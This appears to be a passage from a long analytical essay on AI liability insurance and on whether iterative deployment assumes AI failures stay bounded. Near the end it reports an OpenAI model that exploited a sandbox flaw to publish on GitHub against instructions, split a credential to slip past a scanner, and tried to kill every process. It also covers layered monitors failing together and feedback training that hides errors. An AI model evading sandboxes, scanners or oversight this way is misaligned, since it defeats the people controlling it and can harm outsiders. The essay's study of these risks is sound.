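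Insurers appear to have little data on AI risks. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in London's specialist insurance market, surveyed 144 people in the market. Allen reports that most answers were based on opinion instead of data, and that insurers collected little information about how their clients used AI.

Whether AI is insurable therefore depends on how it is used. An insurer with a few thousand claims could probably price coverage for chatbots that answer questions about fares, but the same number of claims would not be enough to estimate the worst damage that an agent with an administrator's password could do.

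### Accumulation

Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims under many policies at once. An insurer can face this risk even if every policy is small.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million if the client has a serious AI failure, and each client has a 1% chance of one in a given year. The insurer expects 10 claims, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, the spread (the standard deviation) is

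$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

so most years cost between about $70 million and $130 million. The bill would exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500.

If all 1,000 clients use the same model and their failures have a single cause, such as a bad update, the average payout is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

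The two insurers would have to charge very different prices because they need different amounts in reserve for a bad year. The first might hold $100 million on top of its premiums, while the second needs about $9.9 billion. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting this money at risk, the reserve adds $8,000 to each of the first insurer's policies and $792,000 to each of the second's. To cover an expected loss of $100,000, the first can charge about $108,000 for a policy, but the second has to charge about $892,000, which hardly anyone would pay. In practice the gap would be smaller, because an insurer can use the same reserve to back its hurricane policies, and a hurricane is unlikely to hit in the same year as the bad update.

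A mixture of the two is more realistic and more dangerous, because past claims would not reveal the shared risk. If each client has a 0.9% chance each year of a failure of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a shared fault that hits every client, the average remains about $100 million. An insurer has a 98% chance of going 20 years without the shared fault, and during those years its accounts look like the first insurer's.

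Insurers can't do much about the cause, but they can limit how much coverage they sell. An insurer willing to lose $500 million to a single event can write 20 policies of $25 million or 500 policies of $1 million. According to Allen, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, usually reduce this problem by pooling risks from around the world, since a flood in Germany doesn't cause an earthquake in Japan, but a bad model update could reach clients in both countries in the same hour.

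The $10 billion bill is a worst case, and real shared faults have been milder. If a fault hit a tenth of the 1,000 clients and cost each $1 million, the insurer would pay $100 million, the same as in an average year. Parametrix estimates that the CrowdStrike outage, the best real example, cost insurers roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion in claims from large American companies. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate that Rooprai and Saini cite. Insurers could absorb an outage the size of CrowdStrike's every few years.

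### What have insurers excluded?

An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy. Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) reports that lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it to the period about twenty years ago when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that nobody had priced.

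Most American insurers build their general liability policies, which pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, on standard wording from a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional forms that an insurer can attach to its policies:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" if they arise out of generative AI. The last category includes libel.
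- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury, so the policy would still pay if somebody got hurt.
- CG 35 08 is for separate policies on products and completed work, and removes injuries and property damage.

If a small firm's AI-written newsletter libeled a competitor, either of the first two forms would leave the firm without cover. If the firm's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured the customer, CG 40 47 would remove the cover but CG 40 48 would not. None of the forms would affect a claim like Moffatt's, because Moffatt lost money but was not injured or libeled.

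Verisk defines generative AI to include any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An insurer might argue that software that scores loan applications produces a response. There is no leading case yet, so it is unclear whether courts would agree.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider clause, which it calls absolute, for policies that protect directors from lawsuits, professionals from claims about bad work, and managers of pension plans. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion includes a client's failure to notice that somebody else's material came from AI.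 Allen points out that, because of the word "alleged", a client could lose its cover when someone merely accuses it of using AI.

More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. Approval allows insurers to use the exclusions, but they may choose not to. AIG, one of the largest insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions and said it filed to keep its options open, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

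Figures on how many insurers use the exclusions are much harder to find. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells the cover their clients would then need. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026, half a year after they came out, that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to quickly adopt some exclusion in most kinds of policy, but also thought they might hold back because a policy without AI cover is harder to sell. To find out, somebody would have to count the policies that insurers have renewed with an exclusion.

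A widely used chart also gives too strong an impression of insurers' retreat from AI risks. The Geneva Association, building on Aon's work, set 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business policy. Allen reports that 90 of the 112 combinations were "Excluded", 9 were limited and 13 were available, and treats this as a picture of the retreat. But many of these combinations would have no coverage even without AI. An employment policy, for example, doesn't pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved. A fair measure of the retreat would count only the combinations that were covered before 2025 and no longer are.

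### What cover can companies still buy?

Rooprai and Saini found that cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. The insurer QBE treats AI as something that amplifies existing cyber risks, so its policy still pays if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident.

The hard cases are losses that an agent causes without a security breach. Cyber policies usually pay only after a specific event, such as an intruder getting into a network. If a company gives an agent network access to repair security flaws, the agent might expose customers' data using only that access. The policy might not pay because nobody broke in. According to Allen, security chiefs have been advised to check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors could leave an agent's actions uncovered.

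Most insurers haven't priced this exposure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimated in July 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention them. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the estimate, and the company sells AI insurance, so it benefits if insurers decide they need a separate product. The same month, Verisk confirmed it was drafting exclusions for agents.

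A small specialist market sells cover for AI by name. Allen and Rooprai and Saini describe several products:

- Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, after evaluating the tool itself.
- Armilla and AXA XL sell cover for AI-specific losses, such as those from false answers.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.
- Testudo covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, including when it causes an injury or a libel claim.

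These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Such a policy would cover most of the failures described so far, including the refund agent's $60,000, but would pay less than half of the $110 million the solar installer is claiming from Google. Testudo won't insure AI developers, or vendors that customise other firms' models, saying that their existing technology policies already cover them.

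Munich Re and Testudo deal with the lack of information differently. Munich Re tests the product, as HSB's inspectors tested boilers. Testudo advertises that it does not carry out invasive audits, so its policy is easier to buy but it knows less about its clients. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should question clients about their safeguards and charge careful ones less, as cyber insurers do. According to Allen's summary of a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, however, cyber insurers competed on price, required few security measures, enforced those requirements inconsistently, and may have encouraged ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

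In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. An increase of that size might be enough to insure separate, modest mistakes, but it would be far below the price of insuring the fully shared mistakes in the example above.

### How much insurance do the developers have?

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Dey (2025) notes that another person put the figure much lower, and that everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Cover of $300 million would be 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout gives as the most one company can insure. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared the $300 million with the $60 billion that OpenAI had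 raised from investors, so the policy would have added only 0.5% to the money available for claims.

OpenAI has also considered a captive, an insurance company that it would own to cover its own risks. A captive can pass some of the risk on to reinsurers, but otherwise it only sets aside its owner's money.

The policy's small size may reflect lawsuits more than the risk of catastrophe. The New York Times and groups of authors were already suing OpenAI when it was looking for insurance, and insurers are naturally reluctant to cover losses that have already begun.

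In the prospectus for its planned share sale, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that no single insurer may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and perhaps not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise, and that Anthropic is describing a possible event, not one that has happened.

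This warning is weak evidence about how likely such an event is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors who lose money can't claim they weren't warned, and Anthropic spent about 94 pages on its risks. The warning is also nearly true by definition, since any sufficiently large disaster would exceed insurers' capacity, whether or not AI caused it. On the other hand, a company selling shares has a reason not to frighten buyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down considerably.

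The prospectus is more informative about ordinary losses. Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic could afford the rest, since the whole settlement was little more than 1% of the roughly $131 billion it had on hand by Mowshowitz's count. That sum is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

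Trout judged in 2025 that Anthropic's survival after a $20 billion liability would depend on its investors, but the company was much poorer then. Today it could probably pay $20 billion by itself, though it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Even if it spent all $131 billion on compensation, it would cover only about a quarter of a $500 billion accident.

Customers are in a weaker position than developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen reports that OpenAI's competitors offer similar terms. The main exception is for copyright and similar claims, against which the big developers promise to protect their customers. Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed promises of this kind that have no cap.

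Suppose the shop with the faulty refund agent pays $1,000 a month for the underlying model. Even if the model caused the $60,000 loss, the shop could recover at most $12,000 under such terms. If its insurer has excluded AI, the shop bears the other $48,000, which it would survive. Now suppose a firm has $500,000 in assets and a $2 million policy. A person injured by its AI system could collect up to $2.5 million, but only $500,000 if the insurer excludes AI. The exclusion makes the firm judgment-proof for losses above $500,000, though it may take more care to avoid smaller losses, since it now pays for them itself.

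### What do exclusions prove?

Insurers may be excluding AI risks because they fear an unbounded loss, lack the data to set a price, or are tired of lawsuits.

An exclusion is poor evidence that the possible damage has no ceiling, because an ordinary policy already limits what the insurer pays. An insurer that sells $10 million of cover pays no more than $10 million in damages, even if the accident does $10 trillion of harm. Boiler insurers protected themselves in the same way. An insurer can therefore cover a risk that has no ceiling, and may refuse one with a low ceiling because it can't work out a price. Policy limits are also a reason not to feel reassured by the specialist policies. Munich Re's willingness to insure a mortgage tool is some evidence about the tool, but a policy with a $25 million limit is no evidence about losses above $25 million.

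A loss that hits many clients at once could ruin an insurer, but this risk, called accumulation, is probably not the main reason for the exclusions. If it were, insurers would treat clients who share a popular hosted model differently from clients who run small models of their own, and Verisk's three forms make no such distinction. Berkley's clause applies largely to directors and professionals, whose typical AI lawsuit is about what they told shareholders or clients. Accumulation does help explain why limits are so low and why cover for developers is so scarce, since a developer's fault would affect all its customers.

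There is better evidence that insurers lack data. According to Allen, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Another reinsurance broker, Gallagher Re, observed that insurers can't evaluate the strongest models, because developers restrict access to some of them and public tests have become too easy to distinguish between them. Insurers sometimes sell cover for a product when they can examine it, as with the mortgage tool.

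If this is the main explanation, many exclusions should be temporary. Cyber insurance followed that path slowly. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow protection and low limits. Insurers then removed hacking from ordinary policies, and large breaches at Target, Sony, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave them enough claims to price cover properly. AI insurers may need longer, because claims from one model may be a poor guide to claims from the next.

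American lawsuits over AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years, according to Gallagher figures in Insurance Journal. Such large percentages suggest a small starting number. Wolfe Research counted about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, which is few for an economy of that size. But that was up 140%, and insurers setting prices care about the trend. At that growth rate, there would be about 11,000 a year by 2028.

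Most of these cases are far from catastrophic. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the lawsuits in Gallagher's figures, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, mainly about privacy and the misuse of personal data, 10.2%. Companies can survive disputes like these and learn from them. If insurers exclude AI to avoid such claims, the exclusions are a sign that sellers have started to bear losses in the ordinary way, though insurers are leaving their clients to pay.

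The dates also make it less likely that insurers were reacting to dangerous AI. Verisk's forms took effect in January 2026, months before any developer disclosed that its agents had attacked outsiders. On 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

Missing data and ordinary lawsuits probably explain most of the exclusions in general business policies, while accumulation explains the low limits and the developers' thin cover. The explanations overlap, since an insurer with no data can't rule out a shared fault. They will be easier to tell apart as claims arrive. With more data, insurers should become willing to cover separate mistakes again, but data would not reduce the damage from a shared fault, so exclusions for shared faults should last longer. According to Rooprai and Saini, some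 cyber insurers are already discussing a narrow exclusion for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations, while continuing to cover other losses.

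## Do arguments for iterative deployment assume that failures stay bounded?

OpenAI follows a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive AI systems gradually and using what goes wrong to make the next one safer. This resembles market correction, except that the developer does much of the learning itself. Some people outside the AI companies defend similar approaches, either because they distrust heavy regulation or because they think AI is fairly easy to control. Their arguments mostly depend on early failures being survivable, although some of their conclusions don't.

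### The argument in steps

The best-known statement of the case is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers should learn from weaker systems while the stakes are fairly low. With some additions from other writers, the argument goes like this:

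1. Nobody can work out from theory and laboratory tests all the ways a new AI system will fail.
2. When people use the system, they reveal failures that the tests missed.
3. The developer can use those failures to make the system and its successors safer.
4. Each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, so most of the lessons still apply.
5. No failure along the way will be so large that society can't recover from it.

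Premise 5 is the condition of bounded damage in its widest sense. Without it, premises 1 to 3 still support the modest conclusion that a developer learns useful things from releasing a model. Someone could accept that conclusion and still think the lessons weren't worth the risk.

A gradual transition to AGI may also be safer than a sudden one, and this doesn't require bounded damage either. Suppose that jumping straight to a very powerful system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, while getting there through three smaller releases carries chances of 1%, 2% and 3%. The gradual route has a total risk of about 5.9%, so it is safer even though any of its releases could end in catastrophe.

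Bounded damage matters when someone concludes that releasing a particular model is safer than holding it back. Suppose that if the developer holds back its current model, the next one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the lessons from releasing the current one would cut this to 6%. If the current model can't cause a catastrophe, releasing it is clearly safer. If it has a chance r of causing one, the chance of getting through both releases safely is

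(1 − r) × 0.94

which is better than 0.90 only if r is below about 4.3%.

Premise 5 is therefore stronger than the argument needs, since the argument still works if the chance of catastrophe is small enough. But someone has to show that the chance is that small. If developers had released 100 comparable models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would give an upper bound on r of about 3%. That bound barely passes the test in this example, and the next model may be more dangerous than any of the hundred.

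### Who states the condition?

In 2023, OpenAI came close to saying that iterative deployment depends on failures staying bounded. It wanted to deploy weaker systems to "minimize" situations in which humanity has one shot to get things right. It also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment "could shift", for example if deployment helped malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. OpenAI said it would then significantly change its plans.

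In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, compares the published text with a draft that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown him. OpenAI changed its aim from avoiding a one-shot scenario to minimizing such scenarios. This is more realistic, and OpenAI thereby concedes that some may remain. It also narrowed a promise to revise "our plans" so that it applied only to "our plans around continuous deployment", which might cover only how OpenAI releases models and not whether it builds them.

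Soares found the promise too vague to understand. He doubted that deploying weak systems would help with the one-shot problems he expects, and suspected OpenAI of rationalising work it enjoyed. He also pointed out that developers can learn from a model by studying how it works inside, without releasing it.

OpenAI's 2023 post also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. OpenAI thought that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and wrote about this transition, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". Developers would then have the least time to learn from one system before the next arrived when the systems were most powerful.

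Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank, generally opposes precautionary rules but treats unbounded damage as an exception. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he argues that such rules interrupt learning by trial and error. But he told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

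This exception is very narrow if a harm has to meet all five tests. It would exclude a 5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, which is not highly probable, though few people would accept that risk for a better product. It would also exclude slow harm like DDT's, which is not immediate. Thierer is more flexible in an earlier post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, where he writes that large aircraft and medicines deserve more scrutiny before sale because they could do catastrophic harm.

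Thierer expects most failures to be small because, in his experience, people fear new things until they want them, and because he thinks existential risks are far rarer than some claim. His examples of excessive caution are Japan's retreat from nuclear energy after Fukushima and the long delay to Golden Rice, a crop that could reduce vitamin A deficiency. These are good evidence that caution can lead to deaths, as Wildavsky also argued, but people could survive and study the failures of these technologies, so the examples are weak evidence about the worst that AI could do.

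### Reasons to expect small failures

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains a much fuller argument that early failures will be small. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to improve because safety limited how much driving could increase from one round to the next.

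"AI as Normal Technology" argues that early deployment in less important settings filters out unsafe systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off and redesign it before it was ever trusted with important decisions. The paper also finds that the safer self-driving companies did better in the market. Waymo, which it describes as cautious, led the industry, while Cruise was closing and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. But regulators contributed to this result, since Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

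One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that the filter can let faulty tools through. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly, but hospitals were already using it on patients when the fault was discovered.

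The filter also can't stop an attacker, who has no reason to wait until a system is reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk of cyberattack. They propose resilience, in much the sense Wildavsky used the word. For example, governments could pay for AI-assisted testing of hospitals' defences and tighten the screening of synthetic biology orders.

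Some advocates of iterative deployment cite the early internet as a precedent. At that time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders gradually caught up by paying people to report flaws and improving browsers and operating systems, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

Resilience increases the size of the failure that society can survive, so it could help make premise 5 true. Unlike the other reasons, it doesn't depend on predicting that failures will be small. But somebody has to do the work in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record so far underwhelming.

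They also describe a failure that might be too large to learn from. Their 2025 essay worries about a company so powerful that it "might take down civilization with it", for instance if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. They propose preventing any company from getting into that position. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intentions as speculative, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero, though it could also show that the risk is real.

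In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose expects failures to be correctable for a different reason. Belrose agrees with the pessimists that if AI suddenly became much more capable, developers might have only one chance to get it right, and attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such jumps. But Belrose thinks they are unlikely, partly because each increase in computing power improves a model less than the one before. If progress is gradual, Belrose argues, developers can use older, thoroughly tested AIs to help control each new one.

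Belrose also uses this reasoning to argue against waiting. A pause in AI training would probably not stop chips from improving, and if their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much stronger models. Holding models back could then raise the risk from later ones above the 10% in the example. This is a serious objection to a long pause that doesn't restrict chips, but a much weaker one to spending another three months testing a model.

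In a later essay, "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They emphasise how much power developers have over a model. A developer can read and change every number inside it, reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly, none of which is possible with a human brain. They conclude, in a passage quoted by a commenter on Byrnes's post, that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely.

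This chain has to hold at every link. If the total risk over ten generations is to stay at 1%, the average risk per generation can't exceed about 0.1%. Pope and Belrose could reply that people would notice and repair most losses of control, so a much higher risk per generation would be acceptable. But that reply works only if the damage from a loss of control is bounded.

The same commenter accepted that the chain works if each generation can make sure the next is properly aligned. It may not work if people merely get useful work out of systems they can't trust, because every AI smarter than humans might behave well until its work became too difficult for a human to check. In answering other points, Belrose wrote that the essay's arguments cover any AI whose internals developers adjust directly during training. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's case. *Quick takes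 on “AI is easy to control”* objects more bluntly that people who get this wrong will die "rather than being able to thumbs-down, retrain, and try again".

### Does steady progress keep the damage small?

The central argument for iterative deployment in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) does not state that failures must stay bounded. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, which developers could only practise for by treating the weaker systems of the time with outsized caution. It gives as an example its 2019 decision to initially withhold its language model GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it argues that people can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

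Steady progress isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the harm a system can do may jump while its ability rises smoothly. Suppose an attack on a power company takes 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 3% of its attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.03), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 72%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the numbers would differ, but the jump could be just as abrupt. OpenAI's models made a jump like this on AISI's Zero Energy network.

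In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now but thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on continuity. Mowshowitz expects the most important jumps to come later, and thinks safety methods may well stop working at about the time their failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater ability would cause both.

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports a related doubt from Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from their predecessors.

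The former policy lead in the title is Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2. He objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the release was already an example of iterative deployment. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He thought OpenAI was now setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless people worried about them had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

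The burden of proof matters a great deal when nobody can measure r, the chance that a release ends in catastrophe. The lack of data favours release if critics have to show that r is high, and waiting if the developer has to show that r is low. Mowshowitz adds that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 immediately, when nobody knew what would happen. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI learned this while it could still withdraw the model.

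OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, but its 2025 post partly answers Brundage. OpenAI writes there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it mentions possible harms as large as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed rather than the model itself. OpenAI therefore accepts that the ordinary argument for iterative deployment has limits, but the post gives no threshold for when a model has reached them.

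### OpenAI's long-running model

The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from a model that OpenAI had not released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which can work on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed.

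Earlier models had usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, but the new one often kept trying. In one case OpenAI had it take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its result on GitHub.

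In another case, the model tried to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. The model's output openly described this as a way to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It built a monitor that follows a whole run, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can stop the model and alert the user.

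OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This strongly supports premises 1 to 3, because the tests missed a problem, use revealed it, and the developer made changes that seem to have worked. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI doesn't describe the model's training in enough detail to test this prediction properly, but the model was clearly effective, and it became harder to contain as a result.

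The episode gives less support to premise 4. Earlier models had seemed safe partly because they gave up, so OpenAI learned too little from them about a model that kept trying.

OpenAI also deliberately kept the damage small by giving only some of its staff access and monitoring the deployment. No customer lost money or left, and no court or competitor forced OpenAI to act, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the market would have corrected the model after a public release.

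The limits on damage were imperfect even inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak happened to help them, but if the model had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have undone it.

In one of the supposedly minor failures, some processes got stuck and the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out. The day after OpenAI published its account, it admitted the Hugging Face break-in, so keeping models inside the company had not been enough to protect outsiders.

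### Knowing when to stop

Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment works only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. OpenAI did stop in this case, but it had an easy signal to act on because the model's early failures were visible and did little harm. A developer gets no such warning if a model's first serious failure is catastrophic.

Mowshowitz also argues that a developer can be bolder with a hosted model than with published weights, because hosting gives the developer better options if something goes wrong. This advantage disappears if the model is capable enough to escape its developer's control, because the developer may then be unable to withdraw it.

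OpenAI's other protection is to use several safeguards at once, so that all of them would have to fail before an accident happens. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will miss only one in 10,000. If the same actions get past every safeguard, all four will miss one in ten. Mowshowitz worries that a capable model's safeguards would tend to fail together, because the skills that defeat one mostly defeat the others. He suggests counting the extra layers as one more chance at most, which would let at least one dangerous action in 100 through. The long-running model supports this worry a little, since the same persistence helped it get around both a sandbox and a scanner.

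OpenAI later stated the condition more firmly, writing in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than humans, without being able to align and control them robustly. This rule is hard to combine with premise 1. If theory and tests can't reveal whether control works, a developer would have to deploy the system to find out, which the rule forbids. The developer would instead have to rely mostly on lessons from weaker systems, whose failures people had survived.

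## Do lessons from survivable failures hold for failures that cannot be survived?

Car makers learn a great deal by crashing a few cars, because the cars they sell are almost identical to the ones they crash. AI developers learn from one model and then build a stronger one, so their lessons have to hold for a system that differs from the one they tested. Those lessons also have to hold on the first critical try, which is the first occasion on which an AI system could cause a failure from which humanity cannot recover.

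When an AI failure that cannot be survived first becomes possible, everything people know about AI failures will come from ones they survived. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists about alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match those of the people it should serve, is over how much of that knowledge will still apply.

### How survivable failures can mislead

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works on it, so researchers should focus on the cases where it fails. Several of the cases he describes involve no sudden leap in ability and no deliberate deception by an AI.

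In one of them, people fix only the problems they can see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the executive's dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the product fails silently. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on human feedback, where people rate the model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This rewards whatever looks good to the rater. One system trained to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it seemed to be grasping it.

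Suppose a model makes 100 serious mistakes a month and its raters notice 80. After training on their ratings, it makes 30, of which they notice 5. Its mistakes have fallen by 70%, but the developer, who sees only the ones raters notice, thinks they have fallen by 94%. The share that nobody notices has risen from 20% to 83%. When OpenAI retrained its long-running model after the failures of July 2026, it faced the same difficulty of telling whether training had fixed the failures or only made them harder to notice.

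People may also not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works, and the design spreads before anyone asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More testing would not have helped, because people were only testing whether it produced power. Asking another AI what to worry about helps only if people can check the answer. If one adviser told a medieval lord that a strange powder would explode and another said it gave visions, a lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not easily tell who was right.

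Wentworth borrows his last case from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Trial and error can show someone how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not whether electing Alice would give Bob the kind of society he wants. In most fields engineers know roughly what they want, but Wentworth thinks finding out what people want is a central problem in alignment.

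All of this can happen with products that never do much damage, so bounded damage does not guarantee learning, but it does give people a second chance. Wentworth writes that organisations hide problems all the time and that the public usually finds out after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived this habit because it is hard to wipe out a species with 20th-century technology.

One commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it works to some degree. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and the result might be good enough. Wentworth replied that companies will do this work anyway, because they want to fix the visible problems customers complain about. He therefore accepts much of the case for market correction but thinks it stops at problems customers can see. His near-certainty that trial and error will fail for AI as capable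 as people seems too strong. The commenter pointed out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth relies on, thinks the effect is much less important.

### What makes a try critical?

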